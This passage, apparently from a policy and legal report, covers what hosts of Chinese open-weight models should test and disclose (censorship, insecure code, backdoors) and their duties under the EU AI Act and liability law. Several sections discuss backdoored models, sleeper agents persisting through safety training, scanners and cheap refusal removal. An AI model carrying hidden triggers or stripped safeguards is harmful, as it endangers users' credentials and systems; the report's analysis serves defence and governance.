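A news assistant is a much harder case. A warning on the host's website won't reach most readers, and they can't notice an omission if they don't already know the story. The host could offer a retrained version, tested for slant as well as refusals in each language the assistant uses, or advise the builder to pick another model for news about China. Recommending another model is cheaper and probably better for a small host. Retraining can also give the host new legal duties in Europe.

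Insecure code matters more than political refusals when a coding agent holds credentials, the passwords and keys that let it act on other systems. A host that finds a gap like Qwen3-Coder's should publish the rate of insecure code for each type of customer and advise defence contractors to use another model. For other customers, a label and a security check on all the code may be enough, because the flaws are in programs that people can inspect before using them.

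Labels work as a response to censorship because the builder can act on them. If the host reports that a model evades questions about Tibet, the builder can send those questions to another model or decide they don't matter for a booking assistant. The harm is also mostly limited to poor answers on known topics.

A host has good reasons to refuse a model once there is a credible finding that it has a backdoor. A label would give the customer almost nothing to act on, because customers can't avoid a trigger nobody knows, and publishing the trigger would let attackers use it. The attacker chooses when to use the backdoor, and the victims may be people who never agreed to the risk. Retraining can't be relied on to remove it, since the sleeper agents in Hubinger and colleagues' experiment kept their backdoors through safety training. Removing a known trigger also doesn't rule out a second.

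A single scanner alarm isn't credible enough to act on. The host should reproduce the behaviour on the exact files it serves, show that the same input doesn't trigger it in a comparable clean model, and ideally have an outside team repeat the test. It should also test the developer's original files. If the behaviour appears only in a third party's converted copy, the host can switch to the original and keep offering the model.

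While it investigates, the host has to decide whether to suspend the model. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, L the loss if it is, and C the cost of suspension to the host and its customers. Suspending makes sense if

p × L > C

In the earlier example of a scanner with a 5% false alarm rate, a flagged model had about a 15% chance of containing a backdoor. Suppose suspending the model costs $300,000. If a stolen credential would cost a coding agent's owner $10 million, the expected loss is 0.15 × $10 million = $1.5 million, and the host should suspend the model. If the only customer uses the model in a maths tool with no private data or access to other systems, and the worst loss is $100,000, the expected loss is $15,000, and the host can keep the model running while it investigates.

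These figures are invented. Most hosts sell one shared service to both kinds of customer without knowing which is which, so the relevant loss is the total across all customers. That total includes the coding agent's $10 million even if nearly everyone else is doing algebra. The host could compromise by suspending tool use first and leaving plain chat running, though a backdoored model could still write flaws into programs.

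### A sample disclosure

A disclosure for customers should be short enough for an application builder to read before choosing a model, and it should link to the full results. The model, host and results below are imaginary. The political test uses the same 100 pairs of questions in both languages, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Item | What the host publishes |
|---|---|
| Origin | Lantern 2, developed by a company in Hangzhou, China |
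| Version | Revision 4c1e of the developer's files, served at 8-bit precision |
| Changes | No retraining. Our malware filter checks requests and answers |
| Political test, English | Refused 30% of questions about China and 10% of matching questions about other countries, a gap of 20 points (10 to 30) |
| Political test, Chinese | Refused 18% and 8%, a gap of 10 points (1 to 19). It also deflected 25% of the questions about China |
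| Code test, English | 580 programs for each of seven types of customer. No significant difference found, but we could have missed gaps below about 8 points |
| Backdoor scan | No fixed-phrase backdoor found. Nobody has measured the scanner's detection rate on models this large |
| Not tested | Other languages, images, slant in long documents, triggers that depend on meaning |
| Advice | Don't use it as the only source on Chinese politics or history |
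| Tests and contact | Tested 9–13 November 2026. We retest after every change. Report problems to the address below |

A sales department will most want to cut the "not tested" line, but without it a builder in Berlin might assume that the English results hold in German. The two political lines also show why one overall score would mislead. A reader who saw only the refusals would think the model was less censored in Chinese, but it deflects so much more often in Chinese that it avoids more questions overall.

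A builder that renames the model should keep at least the origin line. This would serve the aim of the House Homeland Security Committee's recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running".

A completed disclosure form can still be wrong. Microsoft (2025) states in its December 2025 data summary for MAI-DS-R1 that text "is not part of the training data", but its model card describes 460,000 text examples. Whoever completed the summary may have meant something narrower, but a reader would be badly misinformed. Someone who worked on the model should compare the disclosure with the test records before the host publishes it.

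### After launch

A disclosure describes one version of a model, but hosts change versions often. Microsoft's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* introduces the official release, with "substantially enhanced agentic capabilities", of a model that customers had been using as a preview. A host that made this switch would need to repeat its hijacking and tool-use tests above all, because the model's agentic capabilities changed. If a short retest after a smaller change, such as a new filter, gives a clearly different result from the last full test, the host should run the full test again before sending customers to the new version.

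Customers will run into problems that the host's tests missed, so they need somewhere to report them. A useful report includes the prompt, the answer, the time and the model version. If the request came through a gateway, the report also needs a request number so the host can find the log entry. The host should treat a suspected backdoor like any other security flaw and keep the details private while it investigates. Censorship complaints don't need that secrecy, and publishing confirmed cases saves other customers from having to rediscover them. Reports from end users will mostly have to come through the builder.

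The notice a host gives should depend on what has happened. Customers need months of notice before an ordinary retirement, given that DoorDash told the House committees it could take up to six months to replace one of its Chinese models. After a new censorship finding, the host should update its disclosure and email customers. After a confirmed backdoor, the host should stop serving the model immediately and tell customers to replace every password and key the model could reach, because an attacker who already has those credentials could still use them after the customer changes models.

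The host also has to warn any gateway that sends it traffic. If the host suddenly withdraws a model, a gateway like Vercel's might treat this as a failure and pass the requests to the next host, which could be serving the same weights with the same backdoor. Other hosts need the warning for the same reason, even though they are competitors.

Hosts can also stop serving a retrained model for ordinary reasons. OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1* notes that no host on the gateway has served Microsoft's decensored model since 12 December 2025, about eight months after its release. A builder using it for a history tutor would have had to run the weights itself or switch to another model, and returning to the original DeepSeek-R1 would have restored the censorship. Hosts should therefore state in a retirement notice how the suggested replacement did on the same tests.

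After withdrawing a model, the host should keep a copy of the weights, along with the template, serving software, settings and filters it used. An investigator may need all of these to reproduce an answer that a customer received months earlier. The host shouldn't rely on the developer's repository, which the developer can change or delete. Storing the files costs little, since a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte at 8 bits. The host should store a backdoored copy offline and limit who can open it. Privacy makes conversations harder to keep, so once an investigation starts, the host should save the relevant ones before its normal deletion schedule removes them.

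## What the EU AI Act requires of a host

A careful host would voluntarily carry out most of the tests and disclosures described so far, but the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, makes very few of them compulsory for a company that only serves someone else's model. The Act assigns duties by role, and its roles do not describe hosts well.

The AI Act changed in July 2026, when the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act with the changes marked. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) covers the category that includes large language models. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret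 the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A host therefore needs to know whether a rule comes from the Act, from the Commission, or from someone's interpretation of a point that neither addresses.

### What applies on 6 December 2026

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) and most banned practices (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of model providers (Articles 53 to 55) | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
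| Transparency (Article 50) | 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
| New bans on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material (Article 5) | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems, including Articles 25 and 26 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

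The legislators postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The omnibus came into force six days before those rules would have applied, so sources written earlier in the year probably give the wrong date.

### Provider, deployer, importer, distributor

Article 3 defines the roles. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal purposes. An importer is based in the EU and places on the market an AI system that bears the name of a person or company outside the EU. A distributor is anyone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, who makes an AI system available on the EU market. "Placing on the market" means only the first supply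 in the EU, while "making available" covers any commercial supply.

Only the first definition mentions models. Under recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model becomes a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A host that sells only an API, a connection through which a builder's software sends text to the model and gets text back, leaves that step to the builder. On a plain reading, a Paris host selling Qwen this way is neither an importer nor a distributor, although it plays much the same role for a Chinese model as an importer does for foreign goods.

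A regulator could argue that the host's service is an AI system. Article 3 defines the term broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and the service combines the model with a chat template, filters and sometimes the host's own system prompt. The argument is stronger if the host's website has a page where visitors can try the model, because that page is a user interface. The dispute doesn't matter much yet for importers and distributors, because their duties concern only high-risk systems and the legislators have postponed those duties.

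Whether the host is a deployer matters more. The better reading is that a host is not the deployer of its customers' systems, but is the deployer of any AI system it uses itself, such as its own support assistant or the classifier that screens requests for malware. In the holiday-rental example, the rental company is the deployer. It decided to have an assistant, wrote its instructions and put it in front of guests, so it uses the system under its authority. The host controls the machine and can filter the answers or switch the model off. If that were enough to make it a deployer, every cloud company would be the deployer of every AI system on its servers, and would have to organise human oversight of products it knows nothing about.

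Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that develops a model and uploads it to a repository run by someone else is the model's provider, so the provider of Qwen is Alibaba, not Hugging Face. This example doesn't quite cover a company that runs the model and sells its answers, but the same reasoning should apply, because the host didn't develop the model and wasn't the first to supply it in the EU. The Commission lists offering a model through an API or cloud service as a way of placing it on the market, but only when this makes the model available in the EU for the first time. If people in the EU could already download Qwen from Hugging Face, a host that starts selling it later isn't making it available there for the first time.

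A host that sells unchanged weights under its own name doesn't seem to become their provider, since the definition requires developing the model as well as putting a name on it. Under Article 25, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system does become its provider, but the Act has no equivalent rule for models.

### What the model's provider owes

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build the model into AI systems, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 also requires a provider outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing the model on the market.

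The technical documentation must describe how the provider tested the model and what the results were, but this requirement doesn't specify which tests to run. A developer that never asked its model about Tibet could truthfully report that it had no results on the subject. Annex XI, which sets out the documentation's contents, also requires a description of methods for detecting "identifiable biases" in the training data, where applicable. This is the closest Article 53 comes to addressing political slant, and a developer could easily satisfy it with a paragraph about gender bias.

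Even this information goes to providers of AI systems who intend to integrate the model, meaning those who build systems with it. A host that only offers an API has no clear right to it.

Many open-weight developers don't have to write these documents. If a model has no systemic risk and its provider releases it under a free and open-source licence, the provider is exempt from both kinds of documentation and from appointing a representative, but must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. The European Commission reads "free and open-source" strictly. A licence doesn't qualify if it bars commercial use, or if it requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users, as some newer Chinese licences may. The Kimi K2.5 licence is harder to judge. It requires some products to display the model's name, and the Commission allows licences to require credit for the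 developer but not to restrict use according to scale. To qualify for the exemption, the provider also can't charge for access to the model, although it may sell optional services alongside a free download.

To qualify for the exemption, a provider has to publish information on how to use the model, which could help a host. The Commission says this information should cover the model's capabilities and limitations. Refusing to discuss Chinese politics is surely a limitation, so a provider that knows of the censorship and leaves it out of this information has arguably lost the exemption. This is an interpretation, as neither the Act nor the guidelines mention political content in this connection.

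### Models with systemic risk

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

A host can estimate which side of the line a model falls on. A common rule of thumb is

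training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

For a model that uses 40 billion parameters per token and learned from 30 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is a little below the threshold. With more than about 42 trillion tokens, the same model would cross it. The total is cumulative, so later rounds of training count too.

Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, evaluation includes adversarial testing, or red teaming. This is the only duty now in force that clearly requires a developer to test how its model behaves under attack. It should cover weak safeguards, since a model that helps anyone attack a power grid is fairly clearly a systemic risk. A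 planted backdoor in a widely used model could be one too, but the article does not require providers to search for triggers. The case for covering censorship is weaker. The FAQ lists harm to fundamental rights and to society among possible systemic effects. Someone could argue that a model used by hundreds of millions of people harms both if it hides a massacre, but only an ambitious regulator would act on that argument.

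These duties fall on the developer. Many of the models that hosts sell come from developers in China, who don't need a representative in Europe if the open-source exemption applies. The host of such a model may be the only company a regulator can easily reach with questions about it, and the Act gives hosts hardly any duties.

### When another company becomes the provider

Recital 97 recognises that companies can fine-tune a model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when that makes them its provider. The European Commission considers them the provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is that the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

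Decensoring a model comes nowhere near that. Suppose a host retrains the 40-billion-parameter model above on 460,000 examples, as many as Microsoft used for DeepSeek-R1, and that each example is 2,000 tokens long, for a total of 920 million tokens. Then

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (0.92 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

A third of the original compute is 2.4 × 10²⁴, about 11,000 times the compute used for the retraining. If the host can't find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. The retraining used about 1/150 of the lower threshold.

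By contrast, only about a quarter of the compute used to train Cursor's Composer 2 went into its Kimi base. The modification therefore took about three times as much compute as the original model, or nine times the threshold. If that rough figure is right and Anysphere supplies Composer 2 in the EU, Anysphere would probably count as the provider of a new model under the guidelines. Its documentation would need to cover only the modification, including the new training data, because recital 109 limits a modifier's duties to what it changed.

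Compute is a poor measure of how much some modifications change a model's risk. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals costs so little that it must use a negligible share of the original compute, yet it could make the model much more dangerous. The European Commission's FAQ treats the one-third figure as the test, but under the guidelines the figure is only indicative, and whether the systemic risk has changed still matters. A host that removes the safeguards from a model with systemic risk shouldn't rely on being below the threshold.

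A company can also become a provider without training anything. If a developer releases a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its distribution and use in the EU, but another company builds the model into a system and sells that system there, the European Commission treats the second company as the model's provider. A court might reject this interpretation because it stretches the Act's definition: the company neither developed the model nor had it developed.

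The rule covers companies that integrate a model into a system, and the guidelines don't mention companies that only offer a model through an API. Taken literally, this could leave a small application builder with all of a model provider's duties and the host that sold it access with none. The builder would have to document the training of a model it didn't train, and it couldn't use the open-source exemption, because a licence that excludes Europe doesn't guarantee free use. A host should therefore check for licences that exclude the EU and not sell those models to European customers.

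### Duties that attach to AI systems

The rest of the Act mostly concerns systems, and it reaches a host either through its own products or through its customers'.

According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*, Article 50 requires providers to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system and to add machine-readable marks to its output, and requires deployers to disclose deepfakes and AI-generated publications on matters of public interest. The Commission has since published its guidelines, and there is a voluntary code on marking, according to the law firm COBALT. None of this involves testing how a model behaves, so a reader of an AI news assistant will learn that a machine wrote the summary of events in Xinjiang without learning that the summary left out the camps.

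Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Since July it has only required them to take measures to support the development of that literacy, and the European Parliament and Council added that nobody has to guarantee any particular level. A sensible employer might teach its staff that Qwen evades some subjects, but Article 4 doesn't require anyone to find that out.

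The new bans in Article 5 go further. They cover systems intended to produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. They also cover systems intended for other purposes if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The omnibus gives refusal training, filters and abuse detection as examples, and adds that adequate measures must "demonstrably prevent" the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The text doesn't explicitly require testing, but a provider would probably need to test its system to demonstrate this. Since 2 December 2026, weak safeguards have therefore been a legal problem in themselves for this one kind of harm. The bans apply to AI systems, so they affect a host that runs its own image generator more clearly than one that only sells access to a model.

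Article 4a of the omnibus lets providers and deployers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for harmful bias, but it "does not create any obligation" to look for it. Hosts rarely need this permission because they can usually test for bias without personal data. For example, they can compare the code a model writes "for a Uyghur human rights group" with the code it writes for a Kurdish one.

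### High-risk uses and the supply chain

The legislators postponed the strictest rules, which concern high-risk systems. The uses listed as high-risk include recruitment, credit scoring and parts of education. A history tutor that marks pupils' work would probably count as high-risk, while one that only answers their questions probably wouldn't.

From December 2027, the provider of a listed system will have to manage its risks and examine its data for bias that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. This duty might cover code that is less secure for one ethnic group's organisations, but it fits slant about Taiwan less well. Article 15 also requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent and detect attacks such as data poisoning and model poisoning, the Act's term for tampering with pre-trained components. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a search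 for backdoors, and it binds the provider of the high-risk system, which will often be the host's customer.

Deployers of high-risk systems have lighter duties under Article 26. A school using the tutor would have to follow the tutor's instructions for use, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell the provider about any risks it notices. It wouldn't have to test the tutor with matched questions about Beijing and Paris.

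Article 25(4), on the supply chain, is the provision most likely to apply to an ordinary host. The provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a model, tool or service used in it must sign a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. People who publish free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. In theory, then, Alibaba would have to sign an agreement with every European company that puts Qwen into a recruitment tool. In practice, the company's contract is with the host, so its lawyers will ask the host for test results.

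The Act provides for fines on "providers and operators" that breach this paragraph. It defines an operator as a provider, deployer, importer, distributor, product manufacturer or authorised representative. A host that is none of these might have to sign the agreement but face no fine for refusing, although a court could read the fines provision as covering everyone the paragraph binds.

The omnibus also changed paragraph 2. When a customer turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider will have to tell the customer about known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out that use. Because the duty covers only known problems, it gives providers an incentive not to look for them. A provider that has never tested its chatbot for censorship has no findings to disclose.

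### The roles side by side

"Text" in the last column means that the answer follows fairly directly from the Act.

| Role | Duties on 6 December 2026 | Postponed duties | Must it test for hidden behaviour? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of an open-source model without systemic risk | Copyright policy and training summary | None | No | Text |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | All of Articles 53 to 55 | None | Yes, for systemic risks. Weak safeguards probably count; backdoors and censorship are uncertain | Text for the duty, interpretation for what it covers |
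| Company that retrains a model using over a third of the original compute | A model provider's duties, with documents limited to its changes | None | Only if the model has systemic risk | Guidance |
| Company that builds a system on a model whose developer excluded the EU | A model provider's duties | None | Only if the model has systemic risk | Guidance |
| Provider of an AI system | Articles 4, 5 and 50 | Risk management, data and security rules if high-risk | In effect, for safeguards against banned sexual images. Later, partly for bias and poisoning | Text for the duties, interpretation for the tests |
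| Deployer of an AI system | Articles 4, 5 and 50 | Article 26 if high-risk | No | Text |
| Importer or distributor | None specific to the role | Checks on high-risk systems | No | Text |
| Host of unchanged weights through a bare API | Probably none | A written agreement with providers of high-risk systems | No | Interpretation |

### Three hosts

A host in Paris serves Alibaba's Qwen weights by API, unchanged except that it stores them at 8-bit precision. That conversion involves no significant training, so it doesn't make the host a provider of the model. Alibaba developed the model and placed it on the market, and the host's customers provide and deploy the systems built on it. The host currently has almost no obligations under the Act for its customers' traffic, and neither would a host in Virginia serving the same customers. If the Paris host adds a public page for trying the model,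 it is probably providing an AI system, to which Article 50 applies. From December 2027, customers with high-risk products will probably ask the host for a written agreement.

Another host fine-tunes the same model on 460,000 examples and sells it under a name of its own. By the Commission's threshold it isn't a provider. But a court that followed the wording of Article 3 instead could well call it one, because the host developed something and sells it under its own name. Its duties would then cover only the fine-tuning, so it would need a short document on the changes, a copyright policy and a summary of the new training data. These take little work for a host that kept proper records, and it would be prudent to prepare them anyway. Microsoft published a data summary for its version of DeepSeek-R1, though the retraining is very unlikely to have come near the threshold of a third of R1's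 original compute. If this host keeps its new weights private, it can't claim the open-source exemption for them. Under either reading, it doesn't have to test whether the fine-tuning removed the censorship or damaged the safeguards.

The third host puts Kimi behind a chatbot on its own website. This makes the host the provider of an AI system, while Moonshot remains the provider of the model. The host has to tell users that they are talking to an AI, mark the output, support its staff's AI literacy and, if the chatbot makes images, have safeguards against the banned kinds. Using an open-source model doesn't exempt the host. Article 2(12) excludes some systems released under free and open-source licences, but a closed website isn't released under one, and the exclusion doesn't cover Article 50 anyway. If a customer later uses the chatbot to rank job applicants, the customer may become the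 provider of a high-risk system, and the host will have to tell it about known limitations unless the host's terms clearly rule out such uses. This host has the most duties of the three, but it could meet them all without testing how Kimi answers questions about Tiananmen Square.

### Who enforces the rules

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises model providers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It expects to work mainly through technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers when those fall short (CADE, *European Commission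 clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*). It may have little choice, because its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

These powers target model providers. If the Commission ordered Z.ai to withdraw a model from the EU, hosts would still have copies of the weights. The guidelines don't specify whether a host that isn't a provider would have to stop serving them, so the legal position is unclear, but a host would be unwise to continue.

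National authorities supervise most other cases, including the third host's chatbot, because the AI Office takes over only when the same company or group provides both the system and the model, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The deadline for telling the Commission about national contact points was August 2025, but only eight member states had done so by March 2026, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Breaking the transparency rules can also lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. For small and mid-sized companies the cap is the lower of the two, so a mid-sized host with a turnover of €100 million could be fined at most €3 million over its chatbot. If it became a model provider, the higher cap of €15 million would apply.

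Article 89 lets builders that have integrated a model into their systems complain to the AI Office about the model's provider, and the third host could use this against Moonshot. But the complaint has to allege a breach of the Act. If a builder discovers that Qwen evades questions about Tibet, it can complain that Alibaba left this out of documentation it owed the builder, but not about the evasion itself, because no article forbids it.

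## Who is liable when a hidden behaviour does harm

A regulator can fine a company for breaching the AI Act, but the fine doesn't compensate a person whose photos a faulty program has deleted. For that, she needs a claim under liability law. In the EU, new product liability rules that cover software are due to apply from 9 December 2026. In the United States, judges are applying much older rules to AI case by case.

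### Software as a product in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they took every care. It replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new definition includes software, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, according to recital 13.

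The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. (A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.) A hosted model that was on sale earlier stays under the old rules, but probably not for long, because software that is substantially changed counts as a new product.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its foreseeable uses, its intended users and any cybersecurity rules that apply. Warnings offer limited protection from liability because the European Union, in recital 31, rules out avoiding it "simply by listing all conceivable side effects of a product". A note that a model may write insecure code therefore won't make a dangerous service legally safe.

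It is less clear whether harm from a model's answer is covered. Recital 13 excludes information, including "the mere source code of software", and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper containing wrong health advice was not a defective product. A host could argue that its model's answers are information too. A claimant would reply that the harm came from running the software that produced them. The claimant's argument seems stronger when an agent deletes a folder than when a model writes text that a person chooses to use.

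### Who answers for a hosted model

The manufacturer is liable first, meaning whoever developed the product or put their own name on it and presented themselves as its maker. A host that sells Qwen under its own brand is therefore exposed to liability, although rebranding alone doesn't seem to make it a model provider under the AI Act. A host that keeps the Qwen name might still be the manufacturer of the service around it, since it put together the weights, template, filters and serving software. Courts haven't had a chance to decide this.

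If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue its authorised representative or the importer (whoever placed the product on the EU market). A gateway might count as a distributor. A distributor is liable only if nobody can identify a responsible company in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. A gateway that switches between hosts therefore needs to record which one answered each request.

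The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading software to an open repository doesn't normally count as commercial, but Alibaba also sells cloud services, and a court could decide that its free models help promote those services. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, considers the same problem for a small Austrian business that gives away a tool on its website, and tentatively concludes that the business context matters more than the fact that the tool is free.

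If Alibaba does qualify for the exemption, the host is worse off. Under recital 15, a company that builds non-commercial open-source software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, and the developer is not. The host could also become the importer, because if the free download never counted as a supply to the market, the first company to sell access to the model in the EU may be the one that placed it on the market.

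A host that retrains a model can become the manufacturer of the result if the retraining counts as a substantial modification. Product safety rules may define substantial modification for a particular product. Where they don't, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk. The amount of computing power used doesn't matter. Removing a model's refusals for a few thousand dollars could well be a substantial modification, but teaching it to discuss Tiananmen probably wouldn't be, as long as nothing else changed.

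The host can escape liability if it proves that the defect lies in a part of the product it didn't modify. This is hard to prove for a neural network, because fine-tuning can change nearly all the weights. The best evidence would be results from the same security tests run before and after fine-tuning.

### Evidence, presumptions and what science could discover

The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she shows her claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence, and may require it to compile documents that don't yet exist. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of the new rules, warns that disclosure can reach advice from a company's own lawyers, which isn't confidential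 in many member states.

The court also presumes a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and the claimant doesn't have to explain how the model works. The host can rebut any of these presumptions.

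The host also has a state-of-knowledge defence, under which it isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. The host's own knowledge is irrelevant. A backdoor that only a secret digital signature can trigger might qualify, but a fixed phrase that Microsoft's published scanner would have found probably wouldn't, even if the host had never heard of the scanner. Knowledge that emerges while the manufacturer controls the product also counts, and a host controls its service until it withdraws the model. A detection method published in 2028 could therefore count against the host of a model launched in 2026.

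A hacker's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability for a defect that the hacker exploited. The injured person usually has three years to sue, starting when she learns, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to sue normally expires ten years after the product reached the market.

### Losses the directive leaves out

The directive provides compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and destroyed or corrupted data. Only people, not companies, can claim under it. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used even partly for work.

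Recital 24 also excludes purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination, unless they come with one of the listed kinds of damage. So a pupil who fails an exam because a history tutor left out the Tiananmen killings has no claim, and neither does a company that gets worse code because of its owners' nationality. If a thief copies private photos without deleting them, recital 20 treats this as a leak, which falls under data protection law.

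Most of the hidden behaviour found in Chinese models so far is therefore outside the directive until it causes physical harm, psychological illness or loss of private data. Januschewsky notes that the old €500 deduction for property damage disappears, so even small claims for such losses count.

### Where the new law is in force

EU countries have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany then passed its law and published it on 27 October. According to Januschewsky, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

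A directive binds governments and doesn't directly create duties between private parties. In a country that misses the deadline, a user suing a host will have to rely on the old law, although the courts must interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can.

The national laws will also differ a little. Finland excludes the state-of-knowledge defence, while Germany keeps it except for products of genetic engineering. A host with customers in both countries should plan for the stricter rule. Finland and Sweden propose an easier test for deciding when a case is too complex to prove normally, but Reed Smith doubts that the directive allows this.

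### Other claims in the EU

Contract law covers much of what the directive leaves out, but only for the host's own customer. If the host promises to test every model for insecure code and doesn't, the application builder can claim its financial losses, up to any limit in the contract.

Consumers have extra protection under the 2019 directive on digital content and services. A user who pays with money, or often with personal data, can demand that the trader fix a service that falls short of the contract or of what consumers can reasonably expect, including on security. If that fails, she can get a price reduction or cancel. Disclosing a shortcoming doesn't protect the trader unless the user separately and expressly accepted it. This is probably the best European route for a complaint about censorship, but a partial refund on a €10 subscription is worth little. The user's claim is against the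 company that sold her the service, which can then pursue its suppliers, including the host.

Negligence law varies by country. In France, a person whose fault causes damage generally has to compensate it, even if the loss is purely financial. German law mostly protects listed interests such as health and property, so a business that loses only money usually needs a contract. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove in claims over harm caused by AI. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and created a presumption about causation. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after finding no prospect of agreement. A claim over discrimination or purely financial loss caused by a model therefore depends on ordinary national rules of proof.

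The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for connected products and software, applies in full from December 2027. It covers online services only where they form part of a product, so it probably doesn't cover a host selling a bare API. It does cover a builder that sells an app for people to install, and the builder must take care when using components from other companies. If the builder breaks the Act's requirements and a user loses private data as a result, the user can rely on the presumption that the app was defective.

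### Negligence and product liability in the United States

American liability law comes mostly from the states. To win a negligence case, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused damage the law compensates. Negligence law generally doesn't cover financial loss without injury or property damage, and courts disagree about whether lost data is property damage.

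Liability depends largely on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI, facing a claim that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting in Florida, argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. A host could make the same argument about an unknown backdoor. The argument would be much less convincing for insecure code, because CrowdStrike and others have published their results.

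Product liability usually doesn't require proof of carelessness when a fault is in manufacturing, and sometimes doesn't when it is in design. But it applies only to products, and American courts haven't settled whether an AI service is one. The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her 14-year-old son became attached to a chatbot and killed himself. The company argued that its app was software and not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. In May 2025, the judge let the claim go ahead. The judge treated the chatbot as a product because the complaint concerned its design features, according to the National Law Review.

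For hosts, the more important question in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* is whether a company that supplies a language model for someone else's product can be liable as the maker of a component. The judge let that claim against Google proceed, but the case settled before trial, so no jury decided it. A host is further from the harm than Google was alleged to be. Under the usual American rule, a component supplier is liable if the component itself is defective or if the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the final product. A host that just answers API calls rarely does the second.

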